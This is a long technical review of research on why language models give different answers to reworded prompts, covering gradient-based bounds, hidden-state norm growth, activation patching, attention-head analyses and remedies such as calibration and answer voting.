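A bound that holds for large moves needs a term for the change in the gradient. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, include such a term in their own first-order analysis of a related problem. If the gradient changes by at most κ per unit of distance, and d is the distance moved, then

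|Δ| ≤ ‖g‖ d + κd² / 2

κ is 0.25 in the example, so a move of 3 gives 0.81 + 1.13 = 1.93, which is above the true 1.81. κ is hard to determine for a real language model, and Liu and Chu don't estimate it. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

The paper's reasons for dropping the remainder are also in tension with its main result. The estimate is reliable only if the two hidden states are close, yet the paper explains prompt sensitivity by how far apart they are. How close they must be depends on how quickly the gradient changes, so the only way to check is to compare the estimates with the true shifts. The paper doesn't report this comparison for individual pairs of prompts.

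### How gradient estimates perform elsewhere

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used the same product of gradient and difference to predict how a model's output would change if an internal vector from its run on one prompt replaced the corresponding vector from its run on another. Nanda compared these predictions with the effects of real replacements in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which changing one name changes the correct next word. The estimates were decent for small parts of the model, such as the output of a single attention head, but bad for whole hidden states, which are what Liu and Chu apply the method to. This evidence is indirect because Nanda didn't test reworded instructions, and Nanda also describes the project as incomplete. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) later found two ways the method can overlook important parts of a model.

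Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn the expansion around. They calculate how far the last hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance ε:

radius = ε / ‖J‖

Here J is the table of rates at which each probability changes with each number in the hidden state, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. According to the paper, the guarantee holds only to first order. In the two-token example, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.36, but lowering h₁ by 0.36 changes the probabilities by 0.108.

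A large radius also doesn't mean that the leading answer is unlikely to change. Across 309 varied prompts, the radius had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability, so it tended to be largest where the prediction was least certain. It rose clearly with the gap between the top two tokens only among confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62.

None of these estimates saves work if the goal is only to measure a shift. Computing h1 − h0 requires running both prompts up to the chosen layer, and completing the two runs gives the exact shift. The first-order estimate is useful because it can be divided into contributions from separate parts of the model. Nanda's method computes all of these contributions from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. The bound can't be divided this way because it multiplies two overall lengths.

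### Experiments with eleven small models

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters: three Pythia, three GPT-2, three Qwen1.5 and two Llama3.2. They took 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC Challenge, CommonSenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and 500 from Alpaca. They took the 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues.

For Alpaca, y was the last token of the reference reply. This would be an odd choice if the prompt contained only the request, because the last token is often a full stop and few replies begin with one.

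In Llama3.2-3B on ARC Challenge, the gradient's norm shrank from the early layers to the later ones, while the distance between the hidden states of same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70. Their product rose through the layers, and Liu and Chu report the same trend for all the models and datasets. They conclude that language models separate same-meaning prompts, which keeps the upper bound on the shift high and makes the shift hard to bring close to 0.

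The starting value near 0 is weak evidence of how the model treats meaning. Liu and Chu's formulas use a single vector for each prompt, presumably the hidden state at the last token. Four of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", so their last tokens have the same embedding before the first block. Llama and Qwen models add position information only during attention, so the distance between these four prompts is exactly 0 at that point. It can grow only once attention brings information from the differing earlier words into the last position.

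The bound at this point would also be 0, although the two prompts produce different probabilities. An expansion around only the last position omits what later blocks read from other positions. In Idefics2, a model that processes images and text, Ding and colleagues found that the final token and the answer cue before it had 76 per cent of the gradient at the input, leaving about a quarter for the other tokens. They also prove that after the last block, only the final prompt token can affect the first token of the answer. The bound for the last position therefore leaves out less as the layer gets closer to the output.

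### Why hidden states get longer with depth

The distance grows partly because the hidden states get longer. Each block adds another vector, and a sum of many vectors tends to be longer than any one of them. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, so the sum has a length of about √L. Llama3.2-3B has 28 layers, so the length would be about 5.3.

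Trained models don't follow this rule exactly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the attention and feedforward steps read only a rescaled copy of the hidden state. At the start of training, the outputs of early and late blocks therefore have the same expected length, and late blocks change the hidden state's direction less because it is already long. Training can compensate by giving later blocks larger weights.

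Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, suggest why the hidden state's length might grow across layers. Rescaling makes it hard for a block to subtract old information, but the block can easily outweigh it by writing new information at a slightly larger size. They measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT2-XL, which multiplies the length by 4.9 between layers 5 and 41. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) provide the other figures in the table.

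| Model | Growth in length across the measured layers |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 4.9 times |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 102 times (from 9.26 to 941.86) |

Liu and Chu also tested the last of these models. Their figures for it run from layer 0 to layer 31, although the model has only 16 blocks. They may have counted the attention and feedforward steps as separate layers.

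Longer vectors alone, with no change in angle, could produce a distance like the 70 that Liu and Chu measured. Two vectors at an angle of 20 degrees are 3.5 apart if both have length 10, and 69 apart if both have length 200.

### The comparison with an image classifier

Liu and Chu contrast their result with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained on small pictures in ten classes. The distances between pictures of the same class fell through the first three of its four stages. They argue that prompts with the same meaning lead to different outputs because language models lack this clustering.

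The paper scaled the image features to length 1 before measuring distances, but mentions no such step for the hidden states. They can't have been scaled this way, because some of their reported distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1. The classifier's distances therefore reflect only direction, while the language models' distances also reflect length. Von Strauss's distances between different texts stayed roughly stable when adjusted for length.

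The comparison has other weaknesses. In the classifier's last stage, the distances rose again, which Liu and Chu interpret as the network distinguishing features within a class. A language model also has to predict the next word, which may differ between prompts that have the same meaning but different endings. Liu and Chu themselves cite a study by Wu and Varshney in which language models clustered inputs from the same task.

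A fairer test would scale the hidden states to length 1 and also measure the distances between prompts with different meanings. If prompts with the same meaning stayed much closer together than prompts with different meanings, the model would be clustering them by meaning, even if both kinds of distance grew.

However, the growth in length can't explain why the bound rises. The model rescales the last hidden state before it computes the logits, so doubling the length of the hidden states would double their distance and halve the gradient, leaving the bound unchanged. At earlier layers this holds only approximately, because later blocks add vectors whose lengths don't double. The same effect probably explains why Liu and Chu saw the distance suddenly fall and the gradient jump at certain layers of some Pythia and GPT-2 models. Heimersheim and Turner found that hidden states get shorter in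 parts of some models from EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia.

### What a high bound implies

Each pair of prompts has only one shift, whichever layer the expansion starts from. If the bound were valid at every layer, its lowest value would therefore limit the shift, and a low value in an early layer would guarantee a small shift even if the bound rose towards the output. Liu and Chu instead treat the rise as the reason the shift can't be brought close to 0.

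The shift can be small even when the bound is high, as the move by (0, 3) shows. A model can also be robust without a shift of exactly 0, which the injectivity theorem makes practically impossible.

The appendix also contains evidence that the bound is a poor guide to the size of the shift. Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with three choices of the token y: the correct option, a wrong option and a digit from 0 to 9. The bound was highest for the digits, but the actual shift was clearly smallest for them.

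Liu and Chu argue that the digits' shifts are small because the digits have low probabilities, and two small values can differ only a little. This is true of probabilities but not of log-probabilities, whose shifts depend only on the ratio between the two probabilities.

### Seven kinds of modification

To find out which rewordings are riskiest, Liu and Chu modified a template that tells the model it is "a very helpful AI assistant", gives the question and options, and asks for the letter of the correct answer.

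| Type | What changes |
|---|---|
| First half | "helpful" becomes "useful", "smart" or "friendly" |
| Second half | One word changes, for example "correct" to "suitable" |
| Slight misalignment | "correct" disappears and "below", "carefully" or "now" is added |
| Strong misalignment | The instruction on how to answer moves to the front |
| Typos | Keyboard errors in one to three words |
| Orthographic errors | One to three changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation |
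| Paraphrases | GPT-5.4 replaces one to three words with equivalents |

The first four types change the template and have three versions each. The last three change the body of the prompt and have one version for each number of changes. Some of the replacements are not synonyms, such as "friendly" and "helpful" when describing an assistant. This probably matters little for multiple-choice questions, as the task stays the same.

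In most cases, typos moved the hidden states farthest, followed by orthographic errors and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typo breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that typos and similar damage reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did. Strong misalignment moved the hidden states farther than slight misalignment in every model.

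Whether changes in the first or second half of the template had the larger effect depended on the model. The second half had the larger effect in all three Pythia models and in the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama3.2 models. The two halves had about equal effects in Llama3.2-3B, and the first half had the larger effect in Qwen1.5-4B. Liu and Chu infer that within the newer series, larger models are more sensitive to changes in the first half. But the order reverses in only one model, and GPT-2 shows no consistent trend with size.

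The paper contradicts itself on whether replacing words or misaligning them has the larger effect. The main text reports that misaligned prompts moved farther, with Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge as the example. The appendix reports that modified prompts moved farther "in all cases", but also that its results agree with the main text, so the two names are probably swapped in the appendix.

These comparisons all use distances between hidden states. Liu and Chu say the types with larger distances are more likely to cause prompt sensitivity, but a larger distance only raises the bound. They could have compared the log-probability shifts for the seven types directly, since the models output the log probabilities.

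### The correlation with PSS

Liu and Chu next compared the bound with PSS, which counts how often rewording changes an answer from right to wrong or back. They averaged the bound over all layers and plotted it against PSS, and the line for each model series slopes upwards. They call the two "strongly correlated" in the abstract but give no correlation coefficient in the text.

Each line is fitted to only two or three models. A line through the two Llama3.2 models fits perfectly whatever their values are. With three models, the correlation coefficient would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the bound and PSS were unrelated and each line were equally likely to slope up or down, all four would slope upwards one time in sixteen.

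Other properties of the models could produce the pattern. Models within a series differ in size. Size affects the length of their hidden states and also their accuracy, which limits how high PSS can be. The average over layers includes the early ones, where a bound based on the last position leaves out most of the prompt. Testing the bound against the actual shift for thousands of individual prompt pairs would be far more informative than comparing averages for eleven models.

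### Templates, questions and raw logits

In another experiment, Liu and Chu compared how much the template and the question influence the next token's logit. They fitted a regression that predicts the logit from both, then calculated how much of the variance each explains. The template explained more than the question in every model except GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. They call this result counterintuitive, since a model that answers questions should depend mainly on the question's content.

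Raw logits can't support this conclusion, because changing the template can shift them all by the same amount without changing the output, as between P1 and P3 in the first section. Suppose the logits of the correct options for two questions are 10 and 11 under one template, and 15 and 16 under another. The template then explains 96 per cent of the variance in these logits. But if the logits of all the other tokens are also 5 higher under the second template, the template has no effect on the output.

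The result might also hold for log probabilities, since five of the twelve templates lack an answer cue. Repeating the analysis with the correct option's margin over the highest-scoring wrong option would show how much the template affects the choice of answer.

### Replacing hidden states

Liu and Chu's most direct evidence comes from an intervention. They ran one prompt up to a certain layer, overwrote its hidden state with that of a same-meaning prompt, and let the model finish the computation. They then compared the resulting log probability with that of the second prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average size of the shift fell as follows:

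| Depth of the replacement | Average size of the shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | – |
| One quarter | 1.66 | 33% |
| One half | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 71% |

Later replacements also had a larger effect for every other combination of model and multiple-choice dataset. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

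Liu and Chu don't state in the appendix at which token positions they replaced the hidden states, but they can't have replaced them at every position. If they had, the later blocks would have received the same input as under the second prompt, and the shift would have been 0 at all three depths, apart from rounding. They most likely replaced only the last position, which would also work for prompts with different numbers of tokens.

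In that case, the reduction must reach 100 per cent after the last block for any model and any pair of prompts, because the model computes the next-token scores from the last position alone. Nanda calls the corresponding result in GPT-2 Small obvious for this reason. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which uses similar replacements to study answers to logic problems, leaves out the final block because replacing the answer token there comes close to reading off the other run's scores.

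The more informative values, at intermediate depths, suggest that by three quarters of the way through Qwen1.5-4B, the last position already holds most of the information that makes the two prompts' scores differ. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reworded political statements, where replacing the last position's state in the middle to late blocks could restore the original answer.

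However, the intervention doesn't show that distance is the cause. Overwriting a hidden state removes the whole difference between two vectors, including its direction, and any effect of the wording has to pass through such a difference. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained soft prompts changed the models' preference between two answers much more than random ones of the same length, which suggests that direction matters a great deal. To test distance itself, researchers could move the last hidden state by a fixed amount in different directions, including the direction of a real rewording, and compare the resulting shifts.

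## Finding which parts of the model respond to the wording

Liu and Chu's replacement experiment overwrote a whole hidden state, so it could not single out the part of the model that made two wordings diverge. Testing smaller components, such as attention heads, can narrow the search. The attention step in each block has several heads that work side by side, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in all. Testers use the logit lens, activation copying and head removal to find the components that respond to a rewording.

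### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling step and output matrix to the hidden state after a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This produces a logit for every token, which roughly indicates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A tester can apply the lens to two prompt variants at each layer and look for the first layer where their top predictions differ. Applied to the output of a single attention head, the lens shows which tokens that head makes more likely.

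The lens needs no training, unlike the probes that Pecher and colleagues used, but it finds only information that already lines up with the output matrix. A middle layer may hold the answer in a form that later layers still have to convert, in which case the lens lists unrelated tokens. Like a probe, the lens can't show whether the model uses the detected information.

### Copying activations from one run into another

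*PatchLens* (2026) explains activation patching with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The tester runs the first prompt and saves its activations, the vectors the model's components produce, then runs the second prompt to record its normal answer. In a third run, the tester repeats the second prompt but replaces one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

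For prompt sensitivity, the two prompts would be a wording that works and one that fails. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* gives a formula for the share of a change that a copy removes. Adapted to rewordings, with m for the correct option's lead in logits over its rival, it is

R = (m_failing − m_copied) / (m_failing − m_working)

In the first section's example, B leads A by 1.0 under P1 and trails by 0.2 under P2. If copying one head's output from P1's run into P2's gave B a lead of 0.4, R would be (−0.2 − 0.4) / (−0.2 − 1.0) = 0.5, so that head would account for half of the effect.

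Variants often differ in length, so the tester has to match tokens by content rather than position. The choice of token matters too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) copied activations between prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", in which only the first noun differed. Replacing the activation at that noun changed the answer in early layers, while replacing the activation at the final token changed it in late layers. A tester who copied only the final token's activations would wrongly conclude that the early layers don't matter.

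### Switching components off

To switch off a head, the tester replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the answer changes, the model relied on that head in that run. The head may still matter if the answer stays the same, because another component may have compensated. Zeros can produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an artefact of using averages that can exaggerate how well the remaining components perform the task.

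*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also explains why the direction of an intervention matters. If a correct answer needs two heads at once, copying either head's output from a failing run into a working one breaks the answer, so the tester finds both. Copying just one head's output from the working run into the failing one repairs nothing. If either head is enough by itself, copying one head's output repairs the failing run but doesn't break the working one. Testers should therefore copy in both directions.

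### Attention heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the logit lens with activation copying in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They used 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and reported their main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 17 main tasks were simple, such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a French translation.

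The researchers used two styles of prompt. Instruction prompts describe the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", and they wrote five or six wordings for each task. Example prompts only show solved cases, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On the same set of antonyms, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Only the instruction wordings are strictly variants, because an example prompt gives the model different information.

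Yang and colleagues put each head's output through the lens and looked for words that name the task. They called a head a lexical task head for a prompting style if, on at least 10 per cent of the prompts, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on a list of words for that task. The list for antonyms included "opposite" and "reverse". Head 25 in layer 16, for example, produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

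On average, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both prompting styles, counting only prompts that led to correct answers. Repeating words from the prompt can't explain this overlap, because although "The capital city of Japan is" contains "city", the example prompts never mention cities. The criterion is lenient, however, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. As a check, they had three commercial language models write new lists, and these identified similar heads.

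To test whether the heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by various factors, and copied them into the model as it processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averaging preserves the task, which the prompts share, but not the answer for any one country. Depending on the task, this recovered 10 to 90 per cent of the performance. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, worked less well. In three two-step tasks, such as going from a park to its country and then to the capital, the method recovered 12 to 50 per cent.

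### Weak signals and competing tasks

Yang and colleagues propose that a wording fails when it activates the lexical task heads too weakly for the retrieval heads to pick out the right fact, so the model outputs a different association. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes output the film's name instead of Dodge.

Prompts with correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and those heads' output vectors were longer on average. Adding solved examples also increased the number of active heads and the length of their output vectors. In 14 of the 17 tasks, at least one of these measures correlated with accuracy. This could be one reason few-shot examples usually reduce prompt sensitivity, though more examples could raise accuracy and head activity separately.

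The researchers then tried to repair prompts that had failed. They replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts, multiplied by increasing factors. Some of the failed prompts then led to the correct answer. More retrieval heads also produced the right token, and its logit rose.

The multiplication weakens this evidence, because large factors may give the heads more influence than they ever have with a real prompt. In a test on programming problems, the researchers strengthened the heads associated with Python while the model was writing JavaScript. In one example, a factor of 1 changed nothing, a factor of 6 made the model switch to Python, and a factor of 10 made it repeat the word "Python". The repair therefore shows that these heads can steer the answer, but not that their weakness caused the original failure.

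Yang and colleagues also found failures in which the heads for a competing task became active. In one test, the model had to infer a rule from examples. Given [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it chose the even number from new lists 94 per cent of the time. When the second list was reordered to [4, 3], it never did. Fewer heads for "even" were active, and more heads for "first". But the reordered examples fit the rule "take the first number" equally well, so the model's answers were reasonable. The change had made the prompt ambiguous, unlike a rewording that keeps the meaning.

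The researchers describe lexical task heads as only part of the explanation. Function vectors, another kind of internal task signal identified in earlier work, come from largely different heads, and those heads mostly differ between prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. The method also can't detect a task signal that doesn't translate into words.

### Whether different wordings use the same components

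Researchers disagree on how much processing a model shares across different wordings. Many look for circuits, sets of connected components that together reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that templates for a grammar task fell into two groups with different circuits in GPT-2 small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) sorted prompts into groups without using their labels. Each group contained prompts from a single task, but many groups contained only one variant of that task.

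Differences between circuits need a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one by tracing circuits on two halves of the same data. These circuits overlapped by 65 to 70 per cent, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for a reworded instruction overlapped with the original by 74.9 per cent, so the rewording had no visible effect beyond ordinary variation. Random circuits overlapped by less than 5 per cent.

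The search method can also produce differences between the circuits found for different wordings. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a case in which a standard method found small, accurate circuits for paraphrases of a prompt, but none that reproduced GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the prompt itself.

Interventions test more directly whether components are shared. *RESCUE* (2026) located circuits that cause reasoning errors using one wording of each problem type, then switched off the same circuits on rephrased problems. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and problem type, by an average of 15.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 46.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the components that cause errors must therefore be active under both wordings. This is consistent with the shared heads that Yang and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain why a model succeeds with one wording and fails with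 another.

### Five ways to ask for a count

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced one question through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, using five wordings. The prompt contained "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and a question about how many times the word appeared. With greedy decoding, the model gave the same answer to the original wording in all ten runs.

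The middle columns of the table come from the logit lens. They show the highest-scoring number from 1 to 19 at each point.

| Wording | After layer 11 | Entering layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Count the number of times…" | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| The list first, then the question | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Count "apple" in…" | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
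| "Tally the occurrences of…" | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Under the original wording, the correct number, 10, is in the lead entering layer 26, but the layer's feedforward step replaces it with 14. Venkatesh concludes that this step overwrites a correct count. Under "How many times", 10 also leads entering the layer, but it stays in the lead. The leading number entering layer 26 therefore can't determine whether the model gets the answer wrong.

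The step's effect on the logits doesn't distinguish these two wordings either. It raises the logit of 14, the wrong answer, relative to that of 10 by 1.75 under the original wording and by 1.06 under "How many times", but the model answers incorrectly under only one of them.

The pattern differs for the other wordings. When the list comes first, or the instruction is just to count "apple", 8 already leads before layer 26, so this layer can't have introduced the error. Under "Tally", 8 leads both before and after the layer, yet the model answers 10. Either the last layers correct the number or the lens is misleading. No single value or step separates the successes from the failures, so Venkatesh reports the results for each wording and doesn't name one mechanism for all five.

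Venkatesh places the trigger somewhere before layer 26. This is plausible, since two hidden states can have the same highest-scoring number and still differ in thousands of other ways. The trigger may be at layer 11, where 14 is the highest-scoring number under all three failing wordings and neither of the successful ones. But if 14 had scored highest under three of the five wordings at random, there would be a one in ten chance that those were the three failing ones. The lens reading at layer 11 is also doubtful, because numbers become the model's top tokens only from layer 22 onwards.

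Switching off the feedforward step in layer 26 didn't restore the right answer, 10. The model still answered 14 when the step's output was replaced with zeros, and 11 when it was replaced with the average output from lists of different words. Both changes reduced the lead of 14 over 10, so the step contributes to the error but isn't its only cause. Putting commas between the apples did produce the right answer.

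Venkatesh argues that the hidden states contain the correct count all along, since linear probes recover it almost perfectly from every layer after the embeddings. But each probe was trained and tested on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples. Every extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have recovered the prompt's length instead of the count. Adding varying amounts of filler text would separate count from length.

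### Whether models group prompts by task

Liu and Chu claim that language models push same-meaning prompts apart, but Wu and Varshney (2024) report in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* that models group prompts by task. They first trained a six-layer model on artificial instructions. As training progressed, the hidden states at the last token formed clusters that matched the tasks. Some instructions for different tasks differed by only one word, and the model still mostly placed them in different clusters, so the clusters didn't depend only on how similar the instructions looked.

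They then examined five existing models, using 50 wordings that ChatGPT wrote for each task description. They grouped the hidden states by closeness with k-means, a standard algorithm, and compared the groups with known labels using an F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Label | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | GPT-J-6B | Instruct-GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad task category | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
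| Task description | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Task description and input word | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first row covers only three categories (knowledge, linguistic tasks and translation). The last row is more relevant to prompt sensitivity, because each of its groups contains different wordings of the same request about the same word. These wordings stayed together in the three LLaMA models but not in the GPT-J models. Even the LLaMA result needs caution, because Wu and Varshney took the hidden states at the input word, so all prompts in a group shared their last token, which could itself bring them together. Wu and Varshney also reported only the layer that best separated the broad categories.

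Liu and Chu measured how far apart same-meaning prompts are, while Wu and Varshney measured whether prompts are closer to their own group than to others. These measurements are compatible. Suppose that prompts for the same task are 5 apart in an early layer and prompts for different tasks are 10 apart. If these distances grow to 70 and 300 in a late layer, same-task prompts have moved apart and the clusters have become clearer.

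The conclusions do conflict, because Liu and Chu infer from the growing distances that language models lack clustering. Wu and Varshney's results count against this, but their inputs shared the same last words, which leaves the question open for paraphrases. Even clustering wouldn't guarantee stable answers when two options have nearly equal scores.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

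Interventions could distinguish weak task signals from late overwriting. If a wording activates the task heads too weakly, strengthening them should correct the answer. If a late step replaces a correct answer, switching off that step should restore it. Existing evidence comes from different models and tasks, so it can't show which explanation is more common.

A direct comparison would test one model on both kinds of task, using many checked rewordings with the same ending. For each question, researchers would pair a wording that fails with one that succeeds, change the failing run, and calculate R. They should choose the components using some wordings and test them on others.

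| Change to the failing run | Result if the task signal is too weak | Result if a late step overwrites the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the lexical task heads' outputs from the successful run, without multiplying them | R well above 0 | R near 0 |
| Replace the late feedforward step's output with its average over unrelated prompts | R near 0 | R well above 0 |

The second change uses an average because a late output copied from the successful run could contain the answer. As a control, the researchers would copy the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads. They could also run the distance test proposed in the previous section, in case distance explains the shift better than either mechanism.

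Both mechanisms could also operate together, with weak task heads triggering the late step. To test this, the researchers would copy the heads' outputs again while holding the late step's output at its value from the failing run. If the copy corrected the answer only when the late step's output was not held fixed, the heads would be acting through that step.

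## Making a model or a system less sensitive

People can reduce prompt sensitivity without knowing which mechanism causes it, but their options depend on their access to the model. Anyone can change the prompt or combine the answers to several prompts. Correcting the answer probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and retraining requires the model's weights.

### Clear instructions and solved examples

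The easiest remedy is to state the task, the permitted answers and the form of the reply. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, such instructions made results on MMLU far more consistent, although they made one model less consistent on film reviews. They add only a few tokens to each request, but they probably won't help much if the prompt was already clear.

Solved examples reduce sensitivity in many tests, including those with POSIX, but they also add text that can affect the model's answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favours labels that occur often among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a GPT-3 model answered "negative" almost 90 per cent of the time. The preference for late labels helps explain why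 the order of the examples matters so much.

The formatting of the examples in a prompt can also influence the model. In *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) write each example in a different style. They report that this made several models less sensitive to formatting and improved their overall performance.

Examples in the prompt help some models more than others. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave base models four examples and scored the replies from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.434 to 0.660, and the gap between its best and worst templates fell from 0.449 to 0.300. For Llama3.2-1B, the gap grew from 0.059 to 0.235, because without examples the model scored close to zero under every template. Examples also make every request longer,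 so their total cost grows with the number of requests.

### Combining answers and repairing the prompt

A system can send the same question in several wordings and return the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly for 90 per cent of the wordings in a large pool. For two wordings drawn at random, exactly one gives the right answer 18 per cent of the time. For two majority votes, each over five random wordings, exactly one is right only 1.7 per cent of the time.

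Voting helps much less when the model answers correctly with many wordings but fails with many others. If it succeeds with 60 per cent of the wordings, voting reduces this disagreement only from 48 to 43 per cent. If it succeeds with 40 per cent, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 32 per cent. Five wordings also require five runs. Voting over repeated replies to a single prompt reduces random variation between replies, but the result still depends on that prompt's wording.

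A model can also repair a faulty instruction before using it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared this with other remedies in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, using Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. They searched for the typos and word replacements that hurt accuracy most, so their figures overstate the effect of ordinary mistakes. The table shows what share of its original accuracy a model lost.

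| Remedy | Loss after typos | Loss after word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| One repair | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Up to five repairs in a row | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Up to five repairs by a model trained for this | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several repaired versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Training to make hidden states similar | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing important words with more predictable ones | 11.0% | 18.2% |

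Averaged over both kinds of damage, the repairs reduced the loss by 42 to 59 per cent and voting reduced it by 33 per cent. The voting result is weak evidence about templates written by hand, because the versions used for voting all came from attempts to repair the same damaged instruction. Word replacements were harder to undo, partly because some had changed the meaning, as when "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion". A program that reuses its template needs to repair the instruction only once, so the repair adds little computation.

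### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration corrects the model's preference for certain labels under a given template. The user first runs the template with an empty input, such as "N/A", in place of the text to be classified, for example a film review. If the model still prefers one label, the preference can't come from a review. The user then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

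q(c) = [p(c | review) / p(c | empty)] / Σ_k [p(k | review) / p(k | empty)]

The table shows two made-up templates applied to the same review, with the positive label first in each pair.

| | Empty input | Review | After dividing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.86, 1.33 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Template 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.75, 1.17 | 0.39, 0.61 |

Before calibration, the model classifies the review as positive under template 1 and negative under template 2. After calibration, it classifies the review as negative under both, with identical probabilities.

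The two results match because each template adds its own constant to the difference in log probability between "positive" and "negative". Under template 1, this difference is 0.85 for the empty input and 0.41 for the review. Under template 2, it is −0.41 and −0.85. Calibration subtracts the empty-input value, which leaves the review's contribution of −0.44 in both cases.

Real templates can also change how the review affects the model's scores. Suppose a third template gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the empty input, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the same review. Calibration changes nothing here because the empty-input scores are already equal, so the answer stays positive.

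Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how often the best template depends on the question and found that, on average, a fixed ranking of templates left 54 per cent of the variation in scores on individual questions unexplained. Choosing a better template therefore can't remove most of the variation. The figure doesn't show how often calibration fails, because a template's effect can depend on the question even when calibration could correct it completely. For example, a template that favours "positive" helps on positive reviews and hurts on negative ones.

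Calibration also fails when the empty input isn't neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem in tasks that compare two texts, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question. If both texts are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match because they are identical, and the correction then introduces a new bias. The paper's method, also called batch calibration, instead estimates the model's preference from its predictions on a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. If most reviews in the batch really are positive, however, the correction might mistake their shared label for a bias.

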